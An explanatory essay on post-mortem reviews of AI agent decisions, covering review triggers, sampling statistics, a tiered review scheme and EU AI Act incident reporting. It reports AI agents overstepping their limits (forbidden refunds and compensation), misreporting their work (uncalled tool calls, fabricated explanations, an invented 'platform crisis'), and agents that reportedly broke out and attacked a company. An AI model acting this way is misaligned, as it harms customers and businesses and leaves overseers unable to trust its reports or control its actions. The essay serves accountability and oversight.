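# Post-mortem review of AI-driven decisions: what should trigger a formal investigation, and what investigations have found

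## What a post-mortem review is and where the practice comes from

A post-mortem review, or post-mortem, is an organisation's written account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. Air-safety investigators, hospitals, armies and software companies each developed their own version, mostly during the twentieth century. More recently, organisations have begun to apply the practice to decisions that software makes without human approval, and some of the old methods fit those decisions badly.

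### A refund agent and its reviewer

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent handle its refund requests. The agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, here a customer database and a payment system. Shop policy forbids refunds for parcels reported lost if the customer signed for them, but one day the agent starts granting them. Each refund is a valid instruction, so the payment system carries it out. The servers run normally with no error messages, and the agent marks each ticket as resolved. Sixteen days pass before a bookkeeper asks why refunds have doubled.

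The case is invented, but tests of real models have produced similar failures. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one language model works as an airline's customer-service agent and another plays the customer. Some of the airline's tools execute any well-formed instruction, even if it violates the airline's policy, which exists only as text the model is instructed to follow. With GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. The newer GPT-5.2 did better, but simple checks placed in front of the tools still rejected at least one of its actions in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those rejections were probably mistaken, since one of the four checks had a precision of only 5% with the smaller model.

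A benchmark score can hide the same thing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines GPT-5 runs that earned full marks but broke procedure, according to a second model acting as judge. Thirteen involved policy breaches, including offers of compensation that the agent had no authority to make. Two of the judge's flags turned out to be wrong. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for agents with long-term memory, illustrates one way the shop's agent might have gone wrong. In one scenario, the agent remembers giving full refunds for lost packages, which was correct, and then wrongly gives them to customers who signed for their goods.

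*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, has the investigator start by using logs to reconstruct the inputs (prompts, tool outputs, and data from the environment), the outputs, and the decisions in between. A reviewer of the shop's refunds would therefore need to know the exact policy text in the agent's input, what the database returned about signatures, what the agent had stored in memory, and which version of which model was running.

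The reviewer also asks the shop why the payment system did not check for a signature, whether anyone ever decided that it needn't, and why sixteen days went by. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which presents post-mortems of 22 incidents in a single personal-assistant agent, argues that every report should record how long a failure stayed silent and who finally noticed it. Failures in that system stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. People looking at the output found about 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 automated tests mostly kept passing. Wu included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the 70% is not a rate for agent failures in general, but it does suggest that the bookkeeper in the shop example is realistic.

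### The basic terms

Each refund in the example is an *automated decision*, meaning a choice or action that a software system carries out without a person approving that instance. Somebody at the shop approved the agent, but not the specific refund it paid out on Tuesday afternoon.

An *incident* is an event in which a system's behaviour caused harm or broke a limit set for it. The refunds meet both criteria. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident more narrowly, as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. A forbidden refund that the customer promptly sent back might not count under that definition. Laws also define the word more narrowly, which matters when reporting is mandatory.

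A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because a safeguard worked. If the payment system had refused the first refund, the shop would have had a near miss. It would have lost no money, and a reviewer could still have learned much the same about the agent.

Most post-mortems are small, and a couple of engineers can write one in a shared document. A *formal investigation* also requires a mandate, a named lead, preserved evidence, and a report that others can check. That would be excessive for a handful of wrong refunds, but almost everyone would insist on it if the same agent had cut off people's disability payments.

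A *contributing factor* is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. In the shop's case, possible contributing factors are an ambiguous sentence in the policy, the agent's memory of earlier refunds, a payment tool that validates only the format of requests, and infrequent checks of refund totals. The infrequent checks didn't cause any of the wrong refunds, but they allowed the total cost to grow.

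A *root cause* is a contributing factor that reviewers judge basic enough that removing it would prevent recurrence. The payment tool seems to qualify, because a tool that refused forbidden refunds would have stopped these ones regardless of the agent's reasoning. But reviewers can also ask why the shop built the tool that way, and the answer will involve budgets, deadlines and an assumption that the agent would follow its instructions. Practitioners disagree about whether a single root cause ever exists. In *Adapting to a crunch*, a blog post about presenting an incident analysis, the author recalls that a listener asked whether the contributing factors formed "something like a root cause chain". The author answered with a drawing of boxes and arrows that looked more like a web.

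### Four older traditions

Aviation's rules most clearly separate learning from punishment. In 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, adopted common rules for investigating accidents as an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), now in its thirteenth edition, makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts may still pursue blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings. The practical reason is that a mechanic who expects the investigator's notes to be used at a trial has an incentive to withhold information.

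Aviation also settled early on that outsiders with a stake should have access to investigations. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a state that lost many citizens in a crash may appoint an expert, who can visit the scene, see the factual information that the lead state releases, and receive the final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board goes further and includes the companies concerned in the fact-finding. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats aviation as the gold standard because its investigators almost always trace the organisational decisions behind a technical failure, such as those about maintenance schedules and training.

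Hospitals contributed the idea that a bad outcome is reason enough to discuss a case. In the early 1900s Ernest Codman, a surgeon in Boston, began following up his patients and publishing the results, including his errors, and fell out with many of his colleagues over it. Efforts like his partly led to the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting at which doctors present deaths and complications to their peers and ask what they might have done differently. A patient's death puts a case on the agenda even if nobody has shown that someone broke a rule or a machine failed. The refund agent's servers were healthy, so its case would be reviewed under a process triggered by bad outcomes but not under one triggered by malfunctions.

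The US Army's after-action review dates from the 1970s, when the Army was rebuilding its training. Soon after an exercise, soldiers of different ranks discuss what they meant to happen, what did happen, why the two differed, and what to do next time. They also do this after exercises that went well. The method requires a clear statement of intent to compare with the result, which is often difficult to provide for an AI agent. If the shop's written policy never mentioned signatures, the agent did not depart from it, and the problem is that the policy left out something the managers intended.

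Software engineers borrowed from these practices rather late. The term "blameless post-mortem" spread largely through John Allspaw of Etsy, an online marketplace, who described the company's approach on its engineering blog in 2012. Allspaw argued that engineers who expect punishment leave out details. Without those details, managers cannot understand how the failure happened, so the conditions that caused it remain and can lead someone else into the same failure. He also reasoned that an engineer would not have taken an action unless it made sense at the time. Under the *blameless principle*, reviewers therefore ask how the system let the action seem reasonable, and do not punish the person who took it.

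The obvious objection to blameless reviews is that they excuse carelessness. Allspaw replied that engineers remain accountable in a more useful way, because they have to give a full account and help design the remedy. His reply is fair for honest mistakes, but much less convincing for someone who knowingly ignored a warning.

The 2012 post gave little detail on method, as Etsy (2016) acknowledged when it published a guide for the people who run these meetings. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes how staff meet after an event whose outcome surprised them, build a timeline together, draw lessons from it and recommend changes.

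Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (the company's term for running large software services dependably), turned the idea into a routine office procedure. It defines a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions taken to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions. Teams agree in advance which events require one, and senior engineers check that the draft is complete and the analysis deep enough. The chapter gives the example of an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He rolled it back immediately, described the incident at a company-wide meeting in 2014, and received two bonuses and a round of applause.

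In its chapter on post-mortems, Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and aviation. It also claims that its own post-mortems have led to fewer outages, but gives no figures to support this.

### What changes when the decision came from an AI system

The blameless method relies on testimony, so it protects engineers from blame to encourage them to talk. A reviewer can also question the refund agent and will get fluent answers. But when a language model is asked to explain an earlier action, it generates new text that is not guaranteed to match what produced the action. For example, a lost parcel is a typical good reason for a refund, so the agent may answer that the customer reported the parcel lost, even if that isn't why it issued the refund.

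Agents can be wrong about simpler matters than their reasons. In seven of the GPT-5 cases in *Beyond Task Completion*, the customer confirmed a cancellation or transfer, but the agent never made the tool call to carry it out. Wu describes a case in which a logging bug saved a web error page where the assistant expected news. The model turned the page into a convincing industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the user received it in a routine digest. A reviewer should check an agent's account against the transcript, which is the record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls.

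Repeating the task may not settle the matter either, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. Reddy and colleagues ran each of 50 airline tasks five times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Their measure, pass<sub>k</sub>, is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. It was 29.6% for one attempt and 8.0% for five, which means that only 4 of the 50 tasks succeeded every time. An agent with the same single-attempt score that always did the same thing on the same task would have scored 29.6% for five attempts too. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, which was also a language model, but real customers vary too. If the shop's reviewer replays one of the bad refunds and the agent correctly refuses it, the reviewer can conclude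 very little from that single result.

A wrong outcome also doesn't require a broken component. The airline's cancellation tool works as designed: it checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it. The model sends it a valid request, so an engineer who inspects the tool will find no fault. The failure is in how the system was set up, because everyone relied on the model to apply a rule that no other part of the system enforced. Reddy and colleagues contrast this with a retail tool that checks the conditions for a cancellation itself, and returns an error without changing anything if an agent's request is forbidden.

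Most companies that deploy an agent rent the underlying model from a supplier, which may update or withdraw it on its own schedule. Unlike an airliner's wreckage, the model that approved the refunds may no longer be available to test by the time the bookkeeper raises the alarm. Several models can also handle requests on the same afternoon. The assistant in Wu's study drew on eight suppliers and switched between them automatically when one failed. The shop therefore has to keep its own record of which model handled which request, starting before anything goes wrong.

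The blameless principle still applies when an AI agent made the decision, but it now benefits the people around the agent. Those who wrote its instructions, connected it to the payment system and decided how often to check the totals have careers to protect, and they know much of what the reviewer needs to find out. Blaming the model can give them a convenient way to cut the review short, much as blaming "human error" once did.

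### Reviews, audits, appeals and lawsuits

A post-mortem review starts from a particular event, whereas an audit checks whether a system or organisation meets a standard and can take place when nothing has gone wrong. An appeal determines whether one decision should stand, so a customer the agent wrongly refused can win the appeal without anyone learning why it refused them. A lawsuit determines who is liable and what they owe.

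A legal ruling can assign liability for an AI system's error without a causal analysis, as the case of Air Canada's chatbot shows. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, although no such policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. A post-mortem would have had to establish whether the chatbot made up the policy because it lacked the correct information, but the tribunal did not, because the airline was liable either way.

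The same event can prompt both a technical review and a legal case. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (November 2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face that about 700 AI agents allegedly carried out. OpenAI had already published its own technical report on the attack. After an air crash, ICAO's rules keep the safety investigation separate from liability proceedings, but no equivalent treaty exists for AI agents.

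## Choosing which automated decisions to review

Without such a treaty, a company that runs an AI agent mostly decides for itself which of the agent's actions to investigate. Some laws require it to report the most serious events, but they don't cover most of what goes wrong. An agent can make thousands of decisions a day, too many to review them all, so the company needs a way to choose which ones to review.

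Organisations usually choose what to review by setting *triggers*, conditions fixed in advance that oblige them to open a review. Setting these before a failure matters because, afterwards, the people who decide whether to investigate are often those whose work would be investigated. At Google, common triggers are user-visible downtime or poor service beyond some threshold, any loss of data, an intervention by the on-call engineer (such as undoing a release), a slow resolution, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a post-mortem.

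Google wrote that list for services that break. The refund agent in the invented online shop kept running, lost no data and needed no action from the on-call engineer, so it would not have met most of the criteria on the list. It would have qualified mainly because a bookkeeper, rather than automated monitoring, noticed that refunds had doubled.

### Harm and near misses

Harm is the easiest trigger to justify, and it applies even when nobody yet understands the cause. Google describes a bug in its maintenance automation that took thousands of servers offline at once and slowed service for users. Google's criteria cover that kind of effect, whatever the cause.

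A trigger based on harm misses faults that have not hurt anyone yet and harm that victims never connect with the system. It can also miss harms that look insignificant one at a time but may be severe in aggregate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers want developers to report every AI incident for this last reason.

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guideline for American hospitals, argues against the common practice of reviewing a case only if a patient was harmed. It estimates that near misses are 10 to 300 times as frequent as the harmful events they precede, so a hospital has many chances to fix a weakness before it injures someone.

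To choose which events to review, staff score each one on a matrix that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed for its own hospitals. They rate how severe the event is and how often it is likely to happen, and the two ratings together give a score from 1 to 3. The hospital must review any event that scores 3.

| Likely frequency | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
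| Frequent (several times a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in 1 to 2 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (sometime in 2 to 5 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (sometime in 5 to 30 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For a near miss, the evaluator scores a reasonable worst case instead of the actual result. In one of the guideline's examples, a patient slid off a shower chair and hit his face, hip and shoulder. X-rays showed no fracture, so the actual severity was minor. But the evaluator knew from similar falls that such an injury could be lethal and rated the potential severity as catastrophic, which led to a review. In another example, an alarm failed to sound for a dying patient. The failure made no difference to him because he had a do-not-resuscitate order on record, but it could have killed the next patient.

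One person, not a committee, has 72 hours to do the scoring. The National Patient Safety Foundation also values the matrix as protection against the suspicion that a hospital chooses its investigations to cover things up.

Major harm is the only category in the matrix where frequency decides whether a review is compulsory, because catastrophic events always score 3 and moderate harm never does. That may suit a hospital, but it works badly for the refund agent. Suppose the shop found 80 wrong refunds of $60 each, or $4,800 in total. The hospital scale counts damage below $10,000 as minor, so these refunds would score 1 even if the shop were losing money every day. For frequent events such as falls, the guideline offers an aggregated review, in which staff note the basic facts of each case and a team looks for common causes every three or six months. The shop could review its small wrong refunds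 the same way.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The number of near misses would be a problem for such a system. In the airline tests, a simple check rejected at least one of GPT-5.2's actions in about one in six conversations. If each of these counted as a near miss that required a review, the airline would have to review about a sixth of its conversations.

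### Breaches, interventions and missed alarms

An organisation can also open a review when an agent exceeds a permission or disobeys an instruction, whether or not anyone was harmed. This catches an agent that reads a folder without permission but does nothing with the contents. The trigger works best where software enforces the limit and logs every attempt to cross it. The shop's refund policy existed only as text, so no log recorded the breach. The trigger also misses an agent that follows a bad instruction or does something nobody thought to forbid.

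When a person stops an agent or reverses its action, they have already judged that something was wrong, and recording the event takes almost no extra work. Some of these cases ended well because someone stepped in, so a trigger based on harm would miss them. But a trigger based on interventions only works if someone is monitoring the agent. People also often correct agents over trivial matters, so a company would need to limit the trigger to actions with outside effects, such as payments or deletions. It would also need to keep the follow-up light, because staff will hesitate to stop an agent if every stop brings a week of paperwork.

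A monitoring failure should be a trigger in its own right, and such failures seem to be common in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Engineers took longer to contain the AI incidents (1.12 compared with 0.65 in the study's normalised time units). The researchers attribute this partly to human reports, which often reach the wrong team first.

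Part of the explanation is that 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of service. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A fluent wrong answer does not count as a failed call, so it is often a user who discovers it.

These figures come from one company and mostly predate AI agents. About 85% of the serious incidents classified in the study were degraded performance or failed deployments, which should be easier for monitors to detect than bad decisions. The records also exclude incidents that nobody noticed. Monitors therefore probably catch a smaller share of faulty automated decisions than the study suggests.

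### Complaints, appeals and the faults nobody reports

Twenty similar complaints in a week rarely stem from a misunderstanding, although a single complaint may. A run of overturned appeals is stronger evidence because someone has examined each case and disagreed with the system, though some appeals succeed only because the person supplied new documents. Both triggers rely on people who know they have lost something and have time to object. They rarely reveal errors in the customer's favour, such as undue refunds, because few customers report them.

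Reviewing only the decisions that people complain about can miss most faults. In an invented example, a system makes 100,000 decisions, and 2,000 of them (2%) are faulty. If 5% of the faulty decisions do visible harm and 30% of the people harmed complain, reviewers see 30 cases, or 1.5% of the faulty decisions. Even if everyone harmed complained, reviewers would see only 100 cases, or 5%.

A random sample of 1,000 decisions should contain about 20 faulty ones, and usually between 12 and 29. That is fewer than the complaints produced, and finding them takes much more reading. But reviewers can use the sample to estimate the fault rate for the whole system, which they could not do from 30 complaints. About 19 of the 20 faults will have done no visible harm, so no outcome trigger would have found them.

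The rarer the faults, the more decisions a reviewer needs to sample to find one. If 1% of decisions are faulty, a randomly chosen decision is sound with probability 0.99, and *n* of them are all sound with probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>. This probability first falls below 5% when *n* is 299, so a reviewer who reads 299 randomly chosen decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

The same reasoning gives the *rule of three*. A reviewer who finds no faults in *n* decisions can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below roughly 3/*n*, because the solution to (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 is *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. Finding no faults in 1,000 decisions would put the rate below about 0.3%, which still allows for 300 faults in 100,000 decisions.

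Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If she notices only 80% of them, she needs to read 373 decisions rather than 299.

Sampling usually misses rare disasters. If two of the 100,000 decisions are catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including either, so a company that samples still needs a harm trigger. It can improve its odds by sampling riskier decisions more heavily, for example by reading every refund above $1,000 and extra cases after each change to the system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* attributes 37% of outages between 2010 and 2017 to new software releases and 31% to configuration changes. Outages differ from bad decisions, but introducing a new model version or editing a prompt seems similarly risky.

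### Judging a decision without its outcome

A random sample includes many decisions that ended well, and people find it hard to judge those fairly, as Baron and Hershey showed in 1988. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes the usual experiment. Participants read about a decision, such as a physician's choice to operate, and learn either that the operation succeeded or that the patient died. They then rate the quality of the decision. Those who read about the success tend to rate it higher, even though the decision is the same in both versions.

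This tendency is *outcome bias*. It also appears, though more weakly, when the same person rates decisions with both kinds of outcome. In one version, participants rated ten decisions, then rated them again a week later with different outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of the 1988 study, reports that Baron and Hershey found the effect in people's judgements of their own decisions as well as other people's. The replication describes an unbiased judge as one who considers only what the decision-maker knew at the time.

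Outcome bias can mislead a company both when it chooses decisions to review and when it judges them. Suppose the shop's agent refunds a parcel that the customer apparently signed for, and the courier later admits to forging the signature. The refund now looks wise, although the agent had no information about the forgery. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, a review for surgeons, recommends discussing good results as well as complications and asking whether the team was right for the right reasons. For decisions chosen by sampling, a company can also hide the outcome until the reviewer has written down a verdict. The reviewer should still see the outcome afterwards, because a bad result sometimes reveals a risk that the system should have had information about.

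### When a review is worth its cost

Finding a fault doesn't automatically justify a full review. One reasonable rule is to hold one when

expected recurrences × harm per recurrence × share a review would prevent > cost of the review.

Suppose the refund agent handles 250 requests a day and wrongly grants a refund in 2% of them. That is five wrong refunds a day, which accounts for the 80 in sixteen days. Over the next 90 days it would issue about 450 more, at a cost of $27,000. A review that prevented 70% of that loss would save $18,900. Three people working on it for a week at $80 an hour would cost $9,600, so the review is worthwhile. If the agent made this mistake only once a month, a review would save about $126 over the same 90 days, and the shop should just correct the refund.

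The share of harm that a review would prevent is easy to overstate. The shop could block refunds on signed-for parcels the same afternoon without a review. The review would then have to justify its cost by preventing harm from problems the patch didn't fix, perhaps other policy rules that the payment tool doesn't enforce. The rule is also a poor guide to harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as the loss of disability payments.

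A short triage review can give a rough estimate of the recurrence rate, which answers the more basic objection that nobody knows this rate before investigating. The shop's full review breaks even at about 229 recurrences in 90 days, which is close to 1% of requests. An employee could check 299 randomly chosen tickets against the delivery records, which at two minutes each would take about ten hours and cost $800. If she finds no faults, the rate is probably below 1% and the shop can stop there. If she finds six, the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 4.3%. The full review would then probably be worth doing, though it might lose money if the rate is at the bottom of that range.

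Triage gives reviewers little basis for estimating how much harm a review would prevent, because that depends on the cause. Any estimate may also go out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model.

### From a severity threshold to a proportionate response

England's National Health Service (NHS) has moved from a severity threshold towards something like this cost-benefit reasoning. Its 2015 Serious Incident Framework set out when and how hospitals should investigate "serious" incidents. Mosley and Forsyth write in *The new patient safety incident response framework* that organisations struggled to meet those expectations. NHS England replaced the 2015 framework with the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which abolished the "serious" category and its threshold. Fowler (2022), in *A new approach to patient safety incident response*, welcomed the freedom this gives organisations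 to learn as they see fit.

NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) explains how hospitals should use that freedom. Each hospital studies its own incidents and complaints and writes a response plan for the next 12 to 18 months. If staff already understand a type of incident and are working on its causes, they may record a new case, talk to the people affected and focus on the improvements. If they can't tell whether a case needs a closer look, they make a short assessment, for example by reviewing the patient's notes. They reserve the more demanding methods for incidents they don't yet understand. This fits the decision rule, because another investigation of a familiar kind of fall would prevent very little.

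Some events still require a full investigation, including any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. But the September 2025 version of the guide drops that requirement for "Never Events", a list of serious errors that hospitals should always be able to prevent, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. For those, a hospital now chooses whatever response it considers proportionate.

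The two health bodies disagree about how far to trust the organisation that had the incident. The National Patient Safety Foundation wants an explicit score so that outsiders can see why a hospital did or did not investigate. NHS England regards definitions of harm as arbitrary and subjective, and prefers local judgement. A hospital could then decide that its most embarrassing incidents are already well understood. To limit this risk, a regional NHS board must agree the plan, and the hospital must publish it.

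An AI company usually has no such board overseeing it and can rarely claim to understand its agents' failures well, especially after a change of model. It would do better to keep fixed triggers for investigating the worst events and use discretion only for less serious ones.

### A review process for clinical AI

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hospital case conference to errors that involve clinical AI. A clinician's report, a chart review, monitoring or an audit is enough to start a review. Near misses count, and so do events in which the AI's contribution is uncertain but plausible. If a clinician used a chatbot that the hospital had never approved, the reviewers also examine the lack of validation and logging.

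After someone detects an event, staff record standard facts about it and preserve the evidence. A group from several professions then reviews the case and assigns corrective actions, which the hospital tracks. Clinicians fill in a twelve-field form. Most fields are predictable, such as the tool, the prompt and the output, but clinicians must also state what a safe output would have been and cite a guideline or study to support their concern.

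In one example, a doctor asks a model about a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis whose pill bottle says to take methotrexate daily. The model recommends a refill. A safe output would have flagged the daily dose as a high-risk error, since patients with this disease normally take the drug once a week and daily doses can be fatal. Describing the safe output in writing gives someone else a specific claim to check instead of a vague worry.

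Investigators add the technical details later, including the model version, the system prompt and whether logs existed. If these are unavailable, the review goes ahead anyway and records the gap as a weakness that may need fixing. This is a sensible choice, because otherwise a supplier could avoid scrutiny by keeping poor records. (Mui and colleagues use the word "trigger" differently, for the condition that exposed the weakness, such as the patient's incomplete medication history.)

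The evidence for the proposal is thin. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases along four dimensions and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had co-written the paper. Nobody has yet tested the framework on a stream of real cases. The authors also expect staff to report mainly the near misses in which they realise AI played a part. The framework leaves each institution to set its own threshold for escalating a case.

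### The cost of reviewing too much

With a threshold that low, reviewers could soon have more cases than they can read. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the 2,000 faulty decisions in the earlier example and 5% of the 98,000 sound ones. It produces 1,800 correct alerts and 4,900 false ones, so nearly three in four are false. People who face such a queue every day start to click through it without reading, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicate alerts and ranking the rest. They would allow filters only if others can audit the rules, and would forbid any filter that hides severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

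Full reviews take much more staff time than alerts. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends teams of four to six people who hold several meetings of up to two hours. Five people in four two-hour meetings spend 40 hours in total, not counting interviews. Reviewing all 2,000 faults this way would occupy about forty people full-time for a year. A company that tried it would probably produce perfunctory reports, each copying its cause from the last. Those can be worse than no report, because everyone then regards the matter as closed.

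The foundation considers the worry about workload unwarranted because a hospital can design its matrix around its resources. That may keep the workload manageable, but a hospital that raises its threshold because it is short of staff will open fewer reviews without being any safer. It should at least publish the threshold and the reason for it.

### A tiered scheme

The scheme below is for a company that runs AI agents. It combines ideas from Google's triggers, the hospital matrix, NHS England's short assessments and the sampling arithmetic, but nobody has tested them together.

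| Level | What puts an event there | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Any breach, blocked action, human intervention or complaint | Software or staff record the basic facts, with no meeting |
| Triage | A fault that a person found before the monitors did, a cluster of complaints or overturned appeals, a fault in the random sample, a near miss with a serious worst case, or a request from anyone affected | One person secures the records, scores the worst case within 72 hours, and checks about 300 similar decisions if the recurrence rate is in doubt |
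| Internal post-mortem | Triage suggests that a review would prevent more harm than it costs, or the worst case is serious and nobody understands the cause | A small team writes a report with corrective actions, each with an owner and a date |
| Independent investigation | A death or serious injury, the wrongful loss of income or liberty for many people, or an event in which senior managers have a stake in the answer | A lead from outside the responsible team, with a written mandate, produces a report that others can check |

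A severe event should go straight to the top level without waiting for a triage estimate. If a manager moves an event down a level, the log should show who did it and why. Triage staff will make mistakes, so someone else should regularly reread a random sample of the events they dismissed.

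## Events that the law requires to be reported or investigated

A company can change its own triggers for an investigation, but it must still disclose the events that the law specifies. A duty to report requires someone to tell a public authority that an event happened, while a duty to investigate requires someone to find out why. Several of the main AI laws impose only a duty to report, so an authority can receive a report on time without anyone ever establishing the cause of the event.

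### What counts as a serious incident in the European Union

Several definitions of an AI incident build on one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), or property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could cause such harm, but has not, an *AI hazard*.

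The EU's AI Act uses a similar list but sets a higher bar. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
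- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third item lacks the word "serious", so on a literal reading a breach that affects one person might qualify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), however, companies would report a breach only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The draft is not binding, and a court could prefer the literal reading.

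Under the draft, property damage is "serious" only if it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose. The cost isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The AI system must also have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. Indirect causes count, such as when a system analyzes a scan incorrectly and this leads a doctor to a harmful diagnosis. But the European Commission would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors, which gives companies a reason to blame the user.

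### Reporting and investigating under Article 73

The European Commission's *Article 73*, from the same online edition of the Act, makes providers of *high-risk* AI systems responsible for reporting. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include AI safety components in some regulated products and systems used for purposes listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. The invented shop's refund agent would not be high-risk.

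The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a *widespread infringement* or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

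All these deadlines are counted from when the provider becomes aware of the event, so a provider with poor monitoring gets more time. In Wu's study of a personal assistant, one failure went unnoticed for 60 days. Under a rule like this, the count would not have started until day 60.

Article 73 also requires the provider, after reporting an incident, to carry out the necessary investigations without delay, including a risk assessment and corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files among the changes to consider. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, so it can still repair a dangerous fault quickly.

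This duty is weaker than it may appear. The provider investigates itself, and Article 73 doesn't set a deadline for finishing or require the provider to publish its findings. The duty applies only to reportable incidents, so a provider that decides an event falls below the threshold need not examine it further under this article. The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days, but these concern the product's risk and need not include an inquiry into the cause.

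The European Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows it to open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance, and then to inspect premises and order a company to keep its records. These investigations examine whether the company broke the rules, but a fatal accident can happen even when a company has followed them all.

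### When Article 73 starts to apply

In September 2025 the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, gave August 2026 as the start date for the main rules on high-risk systems. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

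The European Union postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, however, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, and until that rule applies, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. The duty therefore probably has no practical effect before December 2027, although the text is ambiguous.

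The Act will apply to most systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a benefits agency's existing system could make wrong decisions for years before anyone had to report one under Article 73.

If a high-risk system's provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this limit to electricity, gas, water and road traffic. If an AI system that rations electricity blacked out a city, the operator would report the blackout under the EU's cybersecurity or infrastructure rules. Article 73 would apply only if, for instance, the system had systematically cut off poorer districts. On the Commission's reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure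 would rarely apply.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

A separate article of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone, deals with *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. This category covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A company that provides such a model must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay".

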